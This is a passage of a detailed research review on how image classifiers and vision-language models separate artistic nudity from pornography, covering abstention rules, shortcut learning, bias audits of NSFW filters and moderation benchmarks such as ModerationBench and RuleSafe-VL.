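The rule changes when some errors are worse than others. Suppose we score how bad each outcome is, giving 1 to removing an artwork, 10 to leaving pornography up and 0.2 to a review. For the picture that is art 70% of the time, removal scores 0.7 on average and leaving it up scores 3, so a review is the best choice. If no reviewer is available, the platform should remove the picture, although it is probably art. Some removals that look like ignorance of art may result from a calculation like this one, with scores that artists would dispute.

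Reviewers are scarce, so a model can refer only some pictures to them. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of abstentions below a fixed level. But if the picture alone doesn't settle a case, a reviewer who sees nothing else can't settle it either. Abstaining is then worth the money only if the reviewer also sees the caption and the account, or can ask the person who posted the picture.

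Chow's rule is optimal only if the model knows the exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes as impossible in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* shows that the rule requires less information than this. With c = 0.2, for example, the model should answer whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The model still has to know which side of the threshold the probability is on, and *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) criticises much of the research for assuming a useful confidence score exists or only trying to optimise one.

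Writing the threshold into a prompt may not be enough. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open language models with instructions to answer text questions only above a stated level of confidence. With the threshold at 75%, all 12 versions scored worse than a model that always abstained. Changing the format for abstaining affected how often the models abstained, but changing the threshold did not. Wording also mattered. Two paraphrases of the same rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%, while permission to abstain with no threshold led to 55%. Frontier models in earlier work had also scored below constant abstention, but they did abstain more when the threshold rose. None of these questions involved images, so the results are weak evidence of how often a vision-language model would abstain on a nude, but they are a good reason to measure that rate before relying on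 an instruction.

### How people classify nudes

People also rely on the setting. For "Nudity and Framing", published in *Sociological Forum* in 2001, the sociologist Beth Eck interviewed men and women about nude images. They interpreted the images through three main frames: art, pornography and information, which covers science and education. Viewers know which frame to use when an image appears in a museum, a sex magazine or a textbook. The interviewees hesitated over pictures that fit none of the frames, especially ones from popular culture, where a naked body may be used to sell something. Eck suggests that people may settle on one interpretation of an object to get rid of its ambiguity.

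In 2003 Eck reported on 45 interviews about male and female nudes. The heterosexual men and women interviewed shared ready-made ways of responding to a naked woman but had none for a naked man. Men tended to reject a soft-porn picture of a man or say that it did not interest them. People may therefore agree less about Mapplethorpe's men than about Titian's Venus, but interviews like these cannot provide a rate of agreement such as the 70 and 30 in the first example.

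With the right data, researchers could estimate the accuracy limit without training a classifier. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) describes a method based on "soft labels", which give the probability of each label for an image instead of a single answer. The method takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each image (0.30 for the picture in the first example) and averages these values over all images to estimate the Bayes error.

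The probabilities are hard to estimate. We can use the share of annotators who choose each label, but with few annotators this makes pictures look more clear-cut than they are. If three people each see a random appearance of the first picture in its setting and label it correctly, there is a 37% chance that they all give the same label and the picture seems to involve no uncertainty. On average, the estimated uncertainty is 0.21 with three people and 0.29 with ten, compared with a true value of 0.30.

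Estimates can also be too high. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* reports a case where the estimated Bayes error was larger than an image model's test error. No model can do better than the true Bayes error, so the soft labels must have been wrong. For nudes, annotators with different personal standards could easily inflate the estimate, because their disagreement would count as uncertainty about the picture even if they all knew the context.

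A more basic problem is that annotators who see a picture without its setting can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose the correct label for a picture is "pornography" in 30% of the settings where it appears and "art" in the rest. Ten sensible people who know it is usually art will all answer "art", and their agreement will show only that they made the same guess. If Eck is right that people resolve ambiguity by choosing an interpretation, a form that offers only these two answers will hide their doubts. A better study would show the same pictures to separate groups in different settings, let people answer "it depends", and ask what else they would need to know.

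### Shortcut learning

A model can also fail when the picture contains enough information, by relying on the wrong part of it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this problem underlies many failures of deep learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. Training rewards any feature that separates the labels, even if it is unrelated to why people assigned them. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reviews evidence that networks tend to learn easier features, such as a background or a texture, and may classify the same object differently in new surroundings.

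For nudes, the easy features include brushwork, marble and gilt frames. Imagine a training set of 1,000 pornographic photographs and 1,000 artistic nudes, of which 950 are paintings or sculptures and 50 are photographs. The rule "photographs are pornography and everything else is art" labels 1,950 of the 2,000 images correctly, or 97.5%, and would get the same score on a test set with the same mixture. But the rule gets every artistic photograph wrong, and it would label any pornographic drawing as art. On a test with equal numbers of artistic and pornographic photographs, it would score 50%.

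The labels can encourage a model to rely on an image's medium or fame. *PolicyShiftGuard* defines an image as having an artistic context if people recognise it as art, and gives oil paintings, sculptures and "high-art photography" as examples. The definition includes photography, but a model could satisfy much of it by detecting oil paint and memorising famous pictures. Such a model would fail to recognise an unknown student's photograph of a friend as art, even if the student took it for an art class and a local museum would show it.

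Collecting more images from the same sources does not solve the problem because, as *One-Pixel Shortcut* notes, shortcuts persist when the data share a bias, such as similar backgrounds. Researchers would have to add many artistic photographs and pornographic paintings, or change one feature at a time to see what the model depends on. They could put a gilt frame around a pornographic still or crop the frame from a Titian. If the score changes a lot, the model has been relying on the frame.

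Shortcuts also undermine abstention. A model that has learned to associate gilt frames with art may be 99% confident that the framed still is art, so it won't abstain under Chow's rule, which withholds an answer only when confidence is low.

### Traces of context in the picture

The picture itself may supply some of the missing context. People who make pictures for different purposes make them differently, so pose, lighting and composition may reveal the purpose. In *Scandal and the Work of Art*, Alexander and Bowler make the related complaint that American sociologists have studied how people produce, distribute and consume art but have paid relatively little attention to the works themselves. Their article on the nude treats the picture as part of the evidence.

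The objection seems right for typical cases. Riccio et al. base their experiments on familiar contrasts between typical artistic nudes and pornography, such as subjectivity versus objectification. None of these is a simple visual feature, but a model might learn patterns that go with them, much as a curator can often tell a life study from a magazine spread at a glance. This could explain why most images can be classified from their pixels alone, if they can.

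The traces help much less when a picture is reused. At best they are evidence of why someone made it, and they stay the same when someone else uses it for another purpose. For example, Pornhub listed Rubens's *The Three Graces*, but nothing in the brushwork shows this. A copy may carry other signs of where it was posted, such as a site's watermark or a tight crop, and a classifier can legitimately use these as evidence. But they are easy to remove, and a model that depends on them has learned to recognise websites rather than to distinguish artistic nudity from sexual content.

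Individual cues are also ambiguous. Berger emphasized the gaze, but in the 1970s the male nudes in the women's magazine *Viva* often looked away from the camera, while the women in *Playboy* often looked straight at it. The women were especially likely to do so when the picture showed their pubic area. Manet's *Olympia* also looks straight out, as did the Himba women whose gaze the Oversight Board took as a sign of consent. A model would have to interpret the gaze together with the rest of the picture, and might still get it wrong.

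Pornographers can also imitate the visual traces of art or scholarship. Sexualised French postcards once escaped the law by passing as ethnography. If a filter lets through black-and-white photographs with soft side lighting, pornographers can adopt that style. The highest accuracy a model could reach from the picture alone would then fall, because the kinds of pictures that used to appear mostly as art would also appear as sexual content.

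Even reliable visual conventions change over time. Western artists long left out pubic hair, which was fairly common in pornography, so its presence was a useful clue that a picture from that period was pornographic. The pattern has since reversed, and a model that learned the old rule would now draw the wrong conclusion.

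## How well do image classifiers separate artistic nudes from pornography?

Nudity classifiers score highly on the usual tests. Akyon and Temizel (2023), in *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification*, compared several networks on three labelled image datasets. The best F1 scores, averaged over the labels, were 0.95, 0.89 and 0.99, and the networks differed so little that Akyon and Temizel called performance saturated.

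None of these collections separates art from pornography. The most detailed one sorts pictures into porn, hentai (pornographic anime), "sexy", drawings and normal images, so it has no separate label for artistic nude photographs. When Akyon and Temizel tested a network trained on this collection against the other two, they had to convert its labels, and they counted every drawing as safe. The "sexy" category includes explicit nudity in one collection but not in another. A classifier could score 0.95 under such labels and still not help a museum tell artistic nudes from pornography.

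Tests on artworks are rarer, and the results are much worse. They also depend on what kind of evidence the classifier uses.

### From skin pixels to CLIP

According to Riccio et al., the first nudity filters counted the pixels whose colour fell within a range typical of skin and labelled a picture explicit if those pixels made up a large enough share of it. Lighting and differences in skin colour could make the count inaccurate. The filters also flagged pictures of people in bikinis, especially people with larger bodies.

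*A Novel Nudity Detection Algorithm for Web and Mobile Application Development* (2020) describes a program that flags a picture if less than 15% of its skin pixels belong to the face. In an ordinary clothed portrait, most of the visible skin is on the face. In one test picture, the face accounted for 23,411 of 292,900 skin pixels, or 8%, so the program flagged it. All five pictures in the published table are nudes, so the table doesn't show how often the program flags clothed people.

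A convolutional network learns from labelled images which visual patterns predict the label. Its first layers slide small filters across the picture to detect edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these into textures, body parts and scenes, and the last layer turns the result into a score. During training, the software compares the score with the label and adjusts the filters to reduce the error.

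Outsiders can't easily check how much art was in the training data for OpenNSFW2, NudeNet or Private Detector. OpenNSFW2, a version of Yahoo's classifier, started as a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 everyday classes, and its developers then trained it on a private collection of NSFW images. NudeNet's developers first trained it on 160,000 images that Yahoo's model had labelled, so NudeNet may have inherited some of that model's mistakes. The dating app Bumble trained Private Detector on its own data.

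NudeNet also has a detector version that draws boxes around body parts and gives each box a label and a confidence score. *SHIFT* (2026) counts bare feet and bellies as nudity, while *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) counts only female breasts, genitals, buttocks and the anus. A painting of a clothed but barefoot saint could therefore count as nudity in the first study but not in the second.

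The detector also makes more obvious mistakes. At a threshold of 0.45, it flagged 36 of 118 generated images in which the stricter test in *VisualErase* (2026) found no recognisable explicit anatomy. The stricter test had itself missed 4 of 19 positive images in an earlier check. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports that, in a manual review of pictures with only clear nudity, the detector missed some body parts and reported others that were not there.

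CLIP offers a way to classify pictures without training on examples of the classes, which engineers call zero-shot classification. CLIP's training brought the embeddings of matching pictures and captions closer together and pushed the others apart. Someone who wants to classify a nude can therefore write a phrase for each class, such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Porn", and check which phrase's embedding is closer to the picture's. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a picture with embedding u and a phrase with embedding v,

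cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction. If a picture scored 0.27 with the art phrase and 0.24 with the porn phrase (invented numbers), this method would label it art.

### Three classifiers on art and pornography

Riccio et al. could not test the platforms' own systems, which are secret. They used OpenNSFW2, the Private Detector and NudeNet's whole-image classifier as stand-ins. All three belong to an older generation of models, but this is still the main experiment on the question. It used three collections:

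- **Censored art:** 143 contemporary works showing nudity that online platforms had removed between 2016 and 2023. Almost 80 artists had given them to Don't Delete Art, and 67% are photographs or photorealistic drawings.
- **WikiArt:** 3,173 works tagged as male or female nudes in an online art collection. Women outnumber men four to one, and nearly half the works date from 1900 to 1950.
- **Pornography:** 3,043 amateur and professional images from 15 pornographic forums on Reddit. Riccio et al. chose recent posts, so that the classifiers were unlikely to have seen them in training.

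They counted every artwork as safe and every Reddit image as unsafe.

| Share marked unsafe | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Censored art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

The first two rows are false positive rates. The Private Detector has the lowest rates, but it also missed 28% of the pornography. Riccio et al. conclude that it is more permissive towards nudity in general rather than better at recognising art.

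The rates for censored art don't apply to contemporary nudes in general, because the Don't Delete Art collection consists of works that platforms had already censored. Even so, 55 of the 143 works passed all three classifiers. The platforms that censored those 55 may have used stricter models or enforced a rule like Meta's ban on most photographic nudes.

Only 5 of the 88 censored works were flagged by all three classifiers. Those five were no more explicit than the 55 that passed, but the body tended to be in the centre of the picture with less around it.

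On WikiArt, two of the classifiers flagged women more often than men. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of women and 5.5% of men, and the Private Detector flagged 7.7% of women and 4.5% of men. Both differences were statistically significant. OpenNSFW2 flagged about 35% of each.

Classifiers flagged older nudes more often than recent ones. OpenNSFW2 flagged 51% of the female nudes made before 1800 but 21% of those made since 2000. For male nudes, the rate fell from 42% to 18%. NudeNet's rate for female nudes was highest for 1800–1850, at 13.4%, and was 7.9% for works made since 2000. This may be because painters before 1900 mostly painted bodies realistically, while many later ones did not.

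The results for individual artists fit this explanation. All three classifiers flagged 11 of the 53 paintings by Zinaida Serebriakova, who painted naturalistic nudes, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, whose figures are stretched and simplified. But Riccio et al. picked out Serebriakova after seeing the results and did not measure how realistic the pictures were.

### Further training on art

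Riccio et al. then tried fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific collection. They kept all 143 censored works for testing, along with 145 images each from WikiArt and Reddit, and trained on the rest. They changed only the last layer of NudeNet and OpenNSFW2. After fine-tuning, all three classifiers correctly classified more than 95% of the WikiArt and Reddit test images.

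The censored art was a different matter:

| Share of censored art marked safe | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| NudeNet | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Private Detector | 78.5% | 57.9% |

Riccio et al. infer that visual information might not be enough to tell these works from pornography. But their training examples of art came from WikiArt, which is mostly paintings, and most of the censored works are photographs or look like them. A classifier could have done well in training largely by recognising paint, which would not help it recognise artistic photographs. If that happened, one would expect a drop like the Private Detector's 20.6 points. To find out whether visual information is enough, researchers would have to train the classifiers on artistic photographs as well.

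### What CLIP gained, and what it lost

In their last experiment, Riccio et al. gave CLIP five phrases for artistic nudity, such as "Nude Portraiture" and "Human Form in Art", and five for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity" and "NSFW". Each phrase counted as a vote for its class, weighted by its similarity to the picture. Using more phrases improved the results. With all ten, CLIP correctly classified 84.7% of the censored art, 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes and 82.8% of the pornography.

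Riccio et al. compare these recalls with the other classifiers' separately for each collection, which makes CLIP's gain look large. Its recall on censored art was 29.7% higher than NudeNet's in relative terms, but any classifier can pass more art by flagging fewer images of every kind. Averaging a classifier's recall on art with its recall on pornography accounts for both kinds of error.

| | Censored art passed | Pornography caught | Average | Average with WikiArt in place of censored art |
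|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NudeNet | 65.3% | 95.8% | 80.6% | 93.9% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 52.1% | 94.7% | 73.4% | 79.5% |
| Private Detector | 78.5% | 72.2% | 75.4% | 82.4% |
| CLIP | 84.7% | 82.8% | 83.8% | 90.4% |

CLIP scores 3.2 points higher than NudeNet at separating censored art from pornography, but 3.5 points lower when the art comes from WikiArt. CLIP's lead on censored art could easily be due to chance, because there are only 143 censored works and the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points if we treat the two models' results as independent.

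CLIP wrongly flagged about 22 censored works, compared with 50 for NudeNet, but it missed about 520 pornographic images, compared with about 130 for NudeNet. That trade-off might suit an artists' forum but would not suit a children's app. NudeNet might have shown a similar trade-off at a more lenient threshold. Riccio et al. tested each classifier at a single setting, so we would need results across many thresholds to say which one separates the two kinds of picture better.

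CLIP received the same ten phrases with every picture and no caption, title, artist's name or venue, so its only information about a particular work came from the pixels. The experiment therefore cannot show that outside context helped, although Riccio et al. call the method multi-modal, because it combines images with text, and present it as a promising way to bring in context. The experiment also weakens the conclusion they drew from fine-tuning, since the model passed 85% of the censored works and still caught most of the pornography without outside context.

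None of the pornography that CLIP missed showed intercourse, and most of it showed women in refined poses and lighting. CLIP was apparently responding to the look of art photography.

### Does the medium explain the results?

A rule that labeled every photograph pornography and everything else art would classify the WikiArt and Reddit images almost perfectly. On the censored art, it would correctly label only about 33% of the works, because the other 67% are photographs or look like them. All four models did much better than that.

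About 96 of the 143 censored works are photographic in this sense. CLIP passed 121 of the 143, so even if it passed all 47 of the others, it must have passed at least 74 of the 96 photographic works, or 77%. It passed only 17% of the pornographic images, so it was using something besides the difference between paint and photography. By the same calculation, NudeNet passed at least 46 of the 96 before fine-tuning.

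The difference that the classifiers detect need not be artistic. An exhibited photograph may be sharper or better lit than an amateur's Reddit post, or it may be black and white, and the two collections probably differ in many such ways. Separate results for photographs and paintings would have been a useful check, but Riccio et al. did not report them. An artist interviewed for Riccio's 2025 thesis said that platforms censor photography more than other art forms, and Riccio suggests studying the medium as a possible source of bias.

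*UnsafeBench* (2024) provides more direct evidence that medium matters. Qu, Shen and colleagues took real sexual and violent images that classifiers had correctly flagged, used Stable Diffusion to redo them as oil paintings at six strengths, and discarded versions whose content had changed. The classifiers generally caught fewer of the images as the painted style grew stronger.

The experiment was small. Only 17 originals remained after the checks, and some of those were violent rather than sexual. The classifiers had also classified every original correctly, so changing the pictures could only lower the score. Rearranging them into grids lowered it too. But the result is consistent with Qu and colleagues' findings on a larger collection, where NudeNet and two CLIP-based filters often missed AI-generated nudity in an artistic style.

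The labels determine whether those were mistakes. Qu et al. label sexual images unsafe in any medium, though they call it an open question whether unsafe content is still unsafe as art. Riccio et al. label all art safe. A classifier that marks an explicit oil painting as safe is therefore wrong under Qu et al.'s labels but right under Riccio et al.'s.

### Labels from the source, and no human score

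Riccio et al. labelled pictures by source, without having anyone judge them individually. Pictures from Don't Delete Art or WikiArt counted as art, and those from Reddit as pornography. This is a reasonable way to label thousands of images, and it takes account of the venue, as Rea's definition would. But a work can be explicit enough to count as both, like Schiele's drawings, and a restrained nude on a pornographic forum may look exactly like a life study. The classifier isn't given the source, so some of its errors on such pictures may be unavoidable. Riccio's thesis calls the assumption that censored art differs in nature from pornography a "simplification of a complex issue".

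Testing people on the same pictures would show how CLIP compares with human performance. If curators who saw only the images passed 86% of the censored art and caught 84% of the pornography, CLIP would already be close to human performance, but if they managed 98% on both, it would be far behind. Riccio et al. proposed such a comparison in 2024, and the thesis still listed it as future work a year later.

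*UnsafeBench* suggests that people would not agree perfectly on which nudes are pornographic. Its three annotators read the same definitions before labelling almost 13,000 images as safe, unsafe or unusable, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.47. That figure covers hate, violence and nine other categories, so agreement on nudes alone may be higher or lower.

### Women, skin tone and age

The gender gap on WikiArt could come from the paintings, since artists have often posed women more sexually than men. An audit of ordinary pictures suggests the classifiers are partly responsible. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three filters on more than 22,000 pictures of people from two standard collections, assuming the pictures were safe.

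The first filter is a convolutional network that flags a picture if its "porn" score exceeds 0.7. The second is LAION's detector, which adds a small trained network to CLIP. The third, Stable Diffusion's safety filter, compares a picture's CLIP embedding with those of 17 undisclosed concepts and blacks out the picture if any is too close. The table gives false positive rates on Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of images from the web.

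| People in the picture | Convolutional network | LAION's detector | Stable Diffusion's filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women | 1.2% | 18.5% | 5.5% |
| Men | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Darker skin | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Aged 0–14 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Aged 15–29 | 0.9% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Aged 30–64 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Aged 65 or over | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |

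In one collection, LAION's detector flagged pictures of women 28 times as often as pictures of men. It flagged one of 11,685 pictures without people. The gap was smaller in the other collection, MSCOCO, where the detector flagged 5.1% of pictures of women and 0.8% of pictures of men. Stable Diffusion's filter flagged about 1.2% of each group in MSCOCO.

Some of the gap may come from the pictures, because the web collection had loose entry rules and Leu and colleagues did not check every image for nudity or for how much clothing people wore. But most of the flagged women they looked at were eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. They also made heatmaps, which estimate how much each region of a picture contributes to the score. For LAION's detector, the heatmaps usually highlighted faces, especially women's. In one picture, they highlighted a woman's face even though the man beside her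 was much more exposed.

The results for skin tone are less certain. The web collection had 8,607 pictures of people with lighter skin but only 1,048 of people with darker skin, and the convolutional network's 0.1% for darker skin is a single image. Leu and colleagues also reported gender, skin tone and age separately, so the high rate for people aged 15 to 29 might be partly because more of them were women. Many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes, which suggests that bare skin contributed to the flagging.

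Stable Diffusion's filter flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, probably because their shapes resembled some of its 17 concepts. The other two filters passed all the pictures that showed only food.

The audit did not examine art or measure how much real pornography the filters missed. But if a woman's face raises the score of a clothed person, it may do the same for a painted nude. The score would then depend on who is in the picture as well as how the artist portrayed her.

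### Newer classifiers

Newer classifiers probably make some of the older models' errors less often. In *DiffusionDB* (2022), researchers hand-labelled 5,000 Stable Diffusion images to check an NSFW detector. It caught 97% of the unsafe images, but only 32% of the images it flagged were unsafe. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's moderation system flagged a generated image as sexual, human annotators agreed 98.2% of the time. The 32% and 98.2% figures are not directly comparable, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how many of the tested images are unsafe. Neither study reports how its system did on art.

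Nobody seems to have repeated Riccio et al.'s experiment on current classifiers. Riccio's thesis reports the original results again. *KidsNanny* compares newer models, including Freepik's classifier, on 1,054 images from the sexual category of *UnsafeBench*, but doesn't separate art from the rest. Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 of 0.77 in *KidsNanny*, while its developers had reported 0.64 on the same benchmark. Possible reasons include a different threshold, prompt or selection of test images.

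Newer training data does not solve the problem by itself. *Bias at the End of the Score* reports that Freepik's classifier learned from 100,000 images with synthetic labels, so what it learned about art depends on how the art in those images was labelled. A model can also recognise art and still flag it. In an example from *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), an automated judge correctly described a white statue of a nude woman, then marked it as violating the nudity policy.

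Some systems in use do not try to make the distinction. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that Bluesky's "nudity" label covers fine-art photographs, life drawing, naturism and casual selfies, as long as they are not explicit. A user who filters out this label therefore loses the life drawings along with the selfies. A separate label, "sexual-figurative", goes mainly to anime, furry and digitally rendered characters with exaggerated sexual features.

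The older classifiers are still used, mostly where the public doesn't see them. *MONET* (2026), an open collection of 103.8 million images for training image generators, used Bumble's Private Detector and another classifier to remove unsafe pictures. In Riccio et al.'s tests, Bumble's model marked 7.4% of the WikiArt nudes and 21.5% of the censored works as unsafe. *MONET*'s filters were deliberately strict, and the paper acknowledges that they may have discarded safe images. A generator trained on the collection may therefore have fewer artistic nudes to learn from.

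## Do vision-language models use context when they are given it?

Unlike an NSFW classifier, a vision-language model can take as input the caption, the moderation rule and any other context a moderator can describe in words. Two benchmarks from 2026 test how these models use this information, and their results seem at first to conflict.

### From a post to a label

Majumdar and colleagues published the prompts for ModerationBench, their benchmark of Bluesky posts. The prompt describes the model as an expert content moderator, then gives it the policy, the post's text and images, and instructions for the answer. The model returns a short machine-readable record with the code for one label and a confidence score from 1 to 5. It must choose exactly one label, and none of them means "I need more information". In a second message, the researchers asked some models for a brief explanation and exact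 quotations from the policy.

The full policy is 3,014 words long, with 242 words of label definitions, 1,574 of Bluesky's community guidelines and 1,198 of detailed rules. The researchers took the detailed rules for the sexual labels from the documentation of Hive, whose image classifier Bluesky uses, and had the language model Claude Sonnet turn them into policy points.

Other systems vary this procedure. *SafeVision* first uses a language model to put the user's policy into a standard form, and lets the user choose between a bare label and a label with an explanation. In *VMODA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model describe the picture several times, from the objects in it to its implied meaning, and then had a language model compare the descriptions with the rules. They did this because vision-language models missed small details and innuendo when asked for a direct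 verdict, and sometimes refused to give one. But the descriptions can leave out details that matter for art. If they mention a naked woman on a bed but not the brushwork, the language model cannot take the brushwork into account.

### Ordinary posts: ModerationBench

Four of Bluesky's labels concern nudity and sex:

| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Porn | Sexual activity, full-frontal nudity and other overtly sexual material |
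| Sexual | Suggestive poses, settings or partial nudity |
| Sexual-figurative | Cartoons and other art with sexual themes |
| Nudity | Non-sexual nudity, including artistic nudity |

The first and last labels overlap. A frontal life drawing fits both, because the first covers full-frontal nudity and the last covers artistic nudity. The detailed rules don't remove the overlap, since they list directly visible genitals and female nipples under both labels. The only remaining difference is whether the picture has "any sexual intent", which has to be inferred from clues in the picture.

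The headline scores measure only how well a model separates safe posts from unsafe ones, and a post with any of the four labels counts as unsafe. A model that labels Titian's *Venus of Urbino* "porn" therefore gets the same credit as one that labels it "nudity".

On that coarser task, the models did much better than Bluesky's own system. On the 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60, the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 both had 0.52, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had 0.41, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's system. These figures are based on fewer than 30 unsafe posts. Bluesky's system assigns sexual labels by applying fixed thresholds to Hive's image scores, so it doesn't use the caption. In a second test, on 1,000 posts that resembled moderated ones but had no label from Bluesky, annotators judged 35% of the posts unsafe, and Gemini's F1 was 0.83.

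With the definitions alone, the models flagged far more random posts than the annotators did. Detailed policy rules roughly halved the models' flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%.

Majumdar and colleagues report where the models' labels differed on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, spread evenly over nine labels. They don't give an F1 for each label. Gemma 4 often chose "sexual" or "sexual-figurative" where Qwen 3.5 chose "porn". Two annotators preferred Gemma's label in 89% of the disagreements between "sexual" and "porn", and in 62% of those between "sexual-figurative" and "porn". Gemini differed from Gemma in the same direction as Qwen did. The researchers don't say which model the annotators preferred in that comparison, but the model with the best headline score may apply the "porn" label too often.

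The amount of policy text also affected which sexual label the models chose. On random posts, about 95% of Gemma's safe-or-unsafe decisions and 96% of Qwen's stayed the same at every level of policy detail. On the moderated posts, however, "sexual" was one of the two least stable labels, and many of the changes were from one adult label to another.

Another test replaced the detailed rules with precedents, giving the models ten earlier posts for each label. With typical examples, Gemini's F1 was almost the same, at 0.59. Gemma kept the same label for 82% of the moderated posts, but it moved 31 posts from "porn" to "sexual-figurative" and 9 to "sexual".

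Most models flagged too many posts when given examples chosen for their similarity to the new post. The older Gemma 3 wrongly labelled 176 random posts "sexual" with these examples, compared with 30 with typical examples. For a painted nude, the most similar examples would probably be nudes that had been flagged, which could bias the model towards flagging it.

When the prompt contained examples, a filter blocked 11.4% of the moderated posts before they reached Gemini. The sample contained about as many posts labelled "porn" as "nudity", and they made up 17% and 15% of the blocked posts, respectively. The filter therefore seems to have treated non-sexual nudity much like pornography, unless explicit pictures among the examples triggered it. With written rules alone, Gemini refused at most 0.7% of the moderated posts.

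### The same picture in different contexts: RuleSafe-VL

ModerationBench never changes the text attached to a picture, so it cannot show whether the text made a difference. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *RuleSafe-VL*. They collected public rules from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok and broke them into atomic rules, the smallest conditions that can be checked separately. Content rules concern what the picture or text contains, context rules concern the setting or audience, and justification rules concern the purpose of the post.

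The benchmark has 2,166 cases, each pairing an image with a text, and 666 of them involve nudity or sexualised content. Of those 666, 360 are underdetermined, meaning that a missing fact could change the correct outcome.

To see how the four tasks work, suppose a policy bans bare breasts and buttocks except for medical or educational purposes, but withdraws that exception for posts aimed at children. Someone posts Rubens's *The Three Graces* with the words "Look closely at the figure on the right."

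1. **Identify the rules that apply.** The picture shows bare breasts and buttocks, so the ban applies. Nothing in the post states a purpose or an audience, so the model should leave the other two rules inactive.
2. **Work out how the rules interact.** The model gets only the policy for this task. It should answer that a medical or educational purpose overrides the ban, and that an audience of children overrides the exception.
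3. **Decide whether the evidence is sufficient.** A lecturer on breast disease could have written those words, but so could someone with no such purpose. The correct answer is "underdetermined".
4. **Resolve the case with added context.** With a general audience and a medical purpose, the post complies with the policy. With no stated purpose, or with an audience of children, it does not.

Under the strictest score for the fourth task, a model gets credit for a case only if it answers correctly in every context supplied. A model that always answered "non-compliant" would be right in two of the three contexts above but would get no credit.

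The best model on this score was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, at 35.4%. Two trained experts averaged 84.2% on a sample of the cases. The models did better on nudity alone, but Lu and colleagues don't report the experts' score for nudity. The first column below gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the possible labels, and the next two give recall.

| Model, nudity cases only | Identifying rules | Decidable cases recognised | Underdetermined cases recognised | Right in every context |
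|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.5 | 79.2% | 33.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 76.9 | 92.2% | 4.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.2 | 83.2% | 14.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.8 | 68.0% | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.0 | 57.2% | 72.4% | 42.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65.3 | 43.6% | 94.0% | 25.7% |
| LLaVAGuard-7B | 64.7 | 47.6% | 38.8% | 11.1% |

The order of the top models in the last column means little, because the test probably had only 70 cases. Nearly all the percentages in that column correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 70. If so, Qwen3-VL-8B and Claude Opus 4.6 were two cases apart, and each score has a standard error of about six points.

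These scores show that the better models used the context. A model that ignored it would give the same answer each time and score close to zero on cases where the correct answer changed. Tossing a coin for each answer would get both right in 25% of cases with two contexts. On nudity, the best models scored well above that, but they still failed on about half the cases.

A model can fail by repeating its answer after the context has changed. Across the benchmark's three subject areas, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 63% of the contexts where the policy permitted the post and 71% of those where it did not. If these errors were independent, Claude would get both right in about 45% of cases with one context of each kind. It actually got 34.7% of cases right. Cases with more than two contexts may explain part of the difference, and repeated answers could explain the rest.

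Several open models mostly answered "non-compliant". InternVL3.5-8B was right in 99.5% of the forbidden contexts but only 22.4% of the permitted ones. Such a model can look cautious while failing to apply most of the exceptions in its policy. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 90% of the time when the post had no stated purpose and 37% of the time when the purpose was educational. Claude's figures were much closer, at 72% and 65%.

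### Content, purpose and missing evidence

The models were better at recognising a post's content than its purpose. Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored about 83 on content rules, but 70 and 67 on justification rules. LLaVAGuard, a model trained for moderation, had the widest gap, with the highest content score, 84, and a justification score of 36. These results cover all three subject areas, and Lu and colleagues do not report them for nudity alone.

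An exception for art would usually be a justification rule that overrides a content rule, so models' weakness on questions of purpose matters here. Lu and colleagues call the second task, working out how rules interact, the main bottleneck. But a model may not need to identify an override to apply it. On nudity, Gemini 3.1 scored 58.0 on this task and Qwen3-VL-8B only 22.9, yet Qwen did at least as well as Gemini at resolving cases when the context changed.

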